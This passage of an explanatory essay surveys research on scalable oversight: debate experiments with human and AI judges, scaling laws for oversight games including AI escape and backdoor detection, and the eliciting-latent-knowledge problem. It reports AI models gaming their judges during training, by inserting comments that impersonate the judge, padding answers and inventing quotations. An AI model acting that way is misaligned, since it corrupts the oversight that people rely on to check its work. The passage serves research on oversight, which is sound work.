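All these protocols assume that the judge answers the small final question correctly. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 507 people, who judged claims on unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in the debates. For comparison, some people questioned a single AI "consultant" that argued for one answer, right or wrong. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the subject.

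| How people judged | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning one consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Reading a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Group vote after a debate, weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The percentages are consistent with 92 people in the debate condition and 80 in the consultant condition, so the nine-point gap between their final scores could easily be chance. The debate group also started lower and had more room to improve. A score of 57.6 per cent is not much better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Confidence was some guide to accuracy. After a debate, judgements made with confidence of 85 or more out of 100 were right 75 per cent of the time, but only about a quarter of judgements were that confident.

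Rhetoric can also sway judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and name the culprit. In some versions, one side used more jargon, greater length, logical fallacies or an anchoring first impression. These tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right. The researchers used only versions that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so the figure better reflects what a manipulative debater could achieve than what happens in ordinary debates.

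Earlier experiments found that debate helped most when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. That may only mean that debaters are good at finding quotations. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed this advantage. One AI proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, another criticised it, and a weaker AI that could see both the problem and the solution judged it. In three of five combinations of models, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher with the critic than with the proposer alone. The critic in these combinations was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly repeated the critic's objection without testing it. Letting the proposer and critic answer each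 other had no measurable further benefit.

Results for AI judges vary a good deal. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that could be chance. The weakest judges may do better when the AIs cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports that having two models work through their disagreement step by step beat debate by 6.3 per cent for the weakest judge but did slightly worse for stronger ones.

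Training makes checking harder, because the model can learn what the judge overlooks. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model's approval as the reward. The model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 60 per cent of the way through training it did so almost every time. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. When they also trained a critic to attack the solutions, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and, more importantly, stayed high afterwards. The peak was 72.6 per cent without the critic and 77.3 per cent when the reward came from the correct answers.

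The critic soon tried to exploit the judge as well. It won almost every time by writing at great length, until the researchers set a limit. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations. The researchers could see this because they had the answers. They don't know whether the benefits carry over to subjects without an answer key. They expect a judge to find it harder there to tell sound arguments from persuasive ones.

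Researchers can also train models directly to write solutions that are easy to check. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues repeatedly trained models to write solutions that a much smaller model could evaluate. Elasky and colleagues observe that this rewards easy-to-follow reasoning more than true conclusions.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how such methods would hold up as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play four games in which one model tries to get past another, and gave each model a rating like those in chess. They then considered a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which in turn oversees the next. At a total gap of 400 points in general ability, they calculated these chances that the whole chain succeeds:

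| Game | What the overseer has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the true side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the impostor in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

In chess, a player rated 400 points below an opponent would score about 9 per cent. Debate does better because stronger models were hardly any better at winning debates, while stronger judges were better at judging them. But even debate would fail about half the time. The oversight figures come from lines fitted to simple games between 2025 models, and a wargame about escape is very different from a real escape. The contrast between the games is probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

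### Learning what people would believe

Every method so far relies on human answers at some point, which is a problem when the humans are mistaken. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers an AI that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. Planners use its predictions to choose actions. Some plans would look good on camera only because somebody had tampered with the camera. The AI may represent the tampering internally, since it needs this to predict the picture, but people who see only the picture won't know about the tampering.

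In their best-known example, the AI guards a diamond in a vault. The obvious remedy is to train a "reporter", an extra part of the network that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the AI's internal state. People supply the right answers for training, in cases where they are sure of them. Two quite different reporters would do equally well:

| Situation | Reporter that gives what the AI knows | Reporter that predicts what a person would say |
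|---|---|---|
| Diamond there, camera working | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond gone, camera working | No | No |
| Diamond gone, camera showing a recording | No | Yes |

If the training cases include only the first two situations, nothing in the data favours the truthful reporter over the one that predicts what a person would say. If they include the third and the recording fools the people who supply the answers, training favours the predictor. More examples of the same kind don't help. Choosing the simpler reporter may not help either, because predicting a person's answer could be simpler than translating the AI's knowledge into human terms. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, describes that translation as the core difficulty.

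Debate would help if Bob could offer evidence that the judge can check. He might say that the camera is showing a recording and suggest sending a guard to look in the vault. But if nobody can look, the judge can't verify his claim. Irving and colleagues had already noted that two AIs can't usefully debate a coin flip if nobody ever reveals the coin.

Some evidence suggests that a model's knowledge can be recovered in easier cases. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes models trained to make systematic mistakes whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt. A simple classifier applied to the models' activations could usually find the right answer even when the model gave a wrong one. But the researchers knew the right answers, and the models had learned to give them when "Bob" was absent. Neither is true of an AI that knows something no person could have confirmed.

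### Decisions that stay hard to check

Nobody has proved that any particular decision is beyond every human auditor. The impossibility results cover large families of problems, or conclusions that depend on every one of a huge number of judgements. A person who can ask questions and use a rival AI can check much more than she can read. But these methods all need a clear question and something to check the answer against, and they usually need a way to break the question into parts. Many important decisions lack at least one of these.

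Neither debate nor formal proof can supply an agreed standard of fairness. If two AIs debate a prison sentence, they can settle whether the defendant has earlier convictions, but whether four years is ruled too harsh may depend on which judge is on duty. A vote among many judges would be less arbitrary, but it would measure their opinions without showing that they are right.

An auditor can rely on a system's past results instead of its arguments when outcomes arrive quickly. To be 95 per cent confident that a system errs in fewer than 1 per cent of cases, the auditor needs about 300 independent outcomes in a row without an error, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5 per cent. A Go program can produce that many outcomes in a day, but a system that advises on where to store nuclear waste might take centuries to produce one, and it would have been replaced by then.

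Other decisions don't divide into steps. A network may rate a company as likely to fail because of a faint pattern across thousands of figures, none of which means much alone. A debater can point to any one of the figures and the judge can confirm it, but the judge still won't know whether the pattern is real. If it becomes clear within a year whether the company has failed, people can judge how far to trust such ratings by comparing them with what happened.

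A plan for a city's flood defences over the next 80 years has all three difficulties. Engineers can check the strength of a wall and debate the assumptions about rainfall, but they can't wait to see whether the plan works, separate its effects from everything else that changes in that time, or calculate how many homes a wetland is worth.
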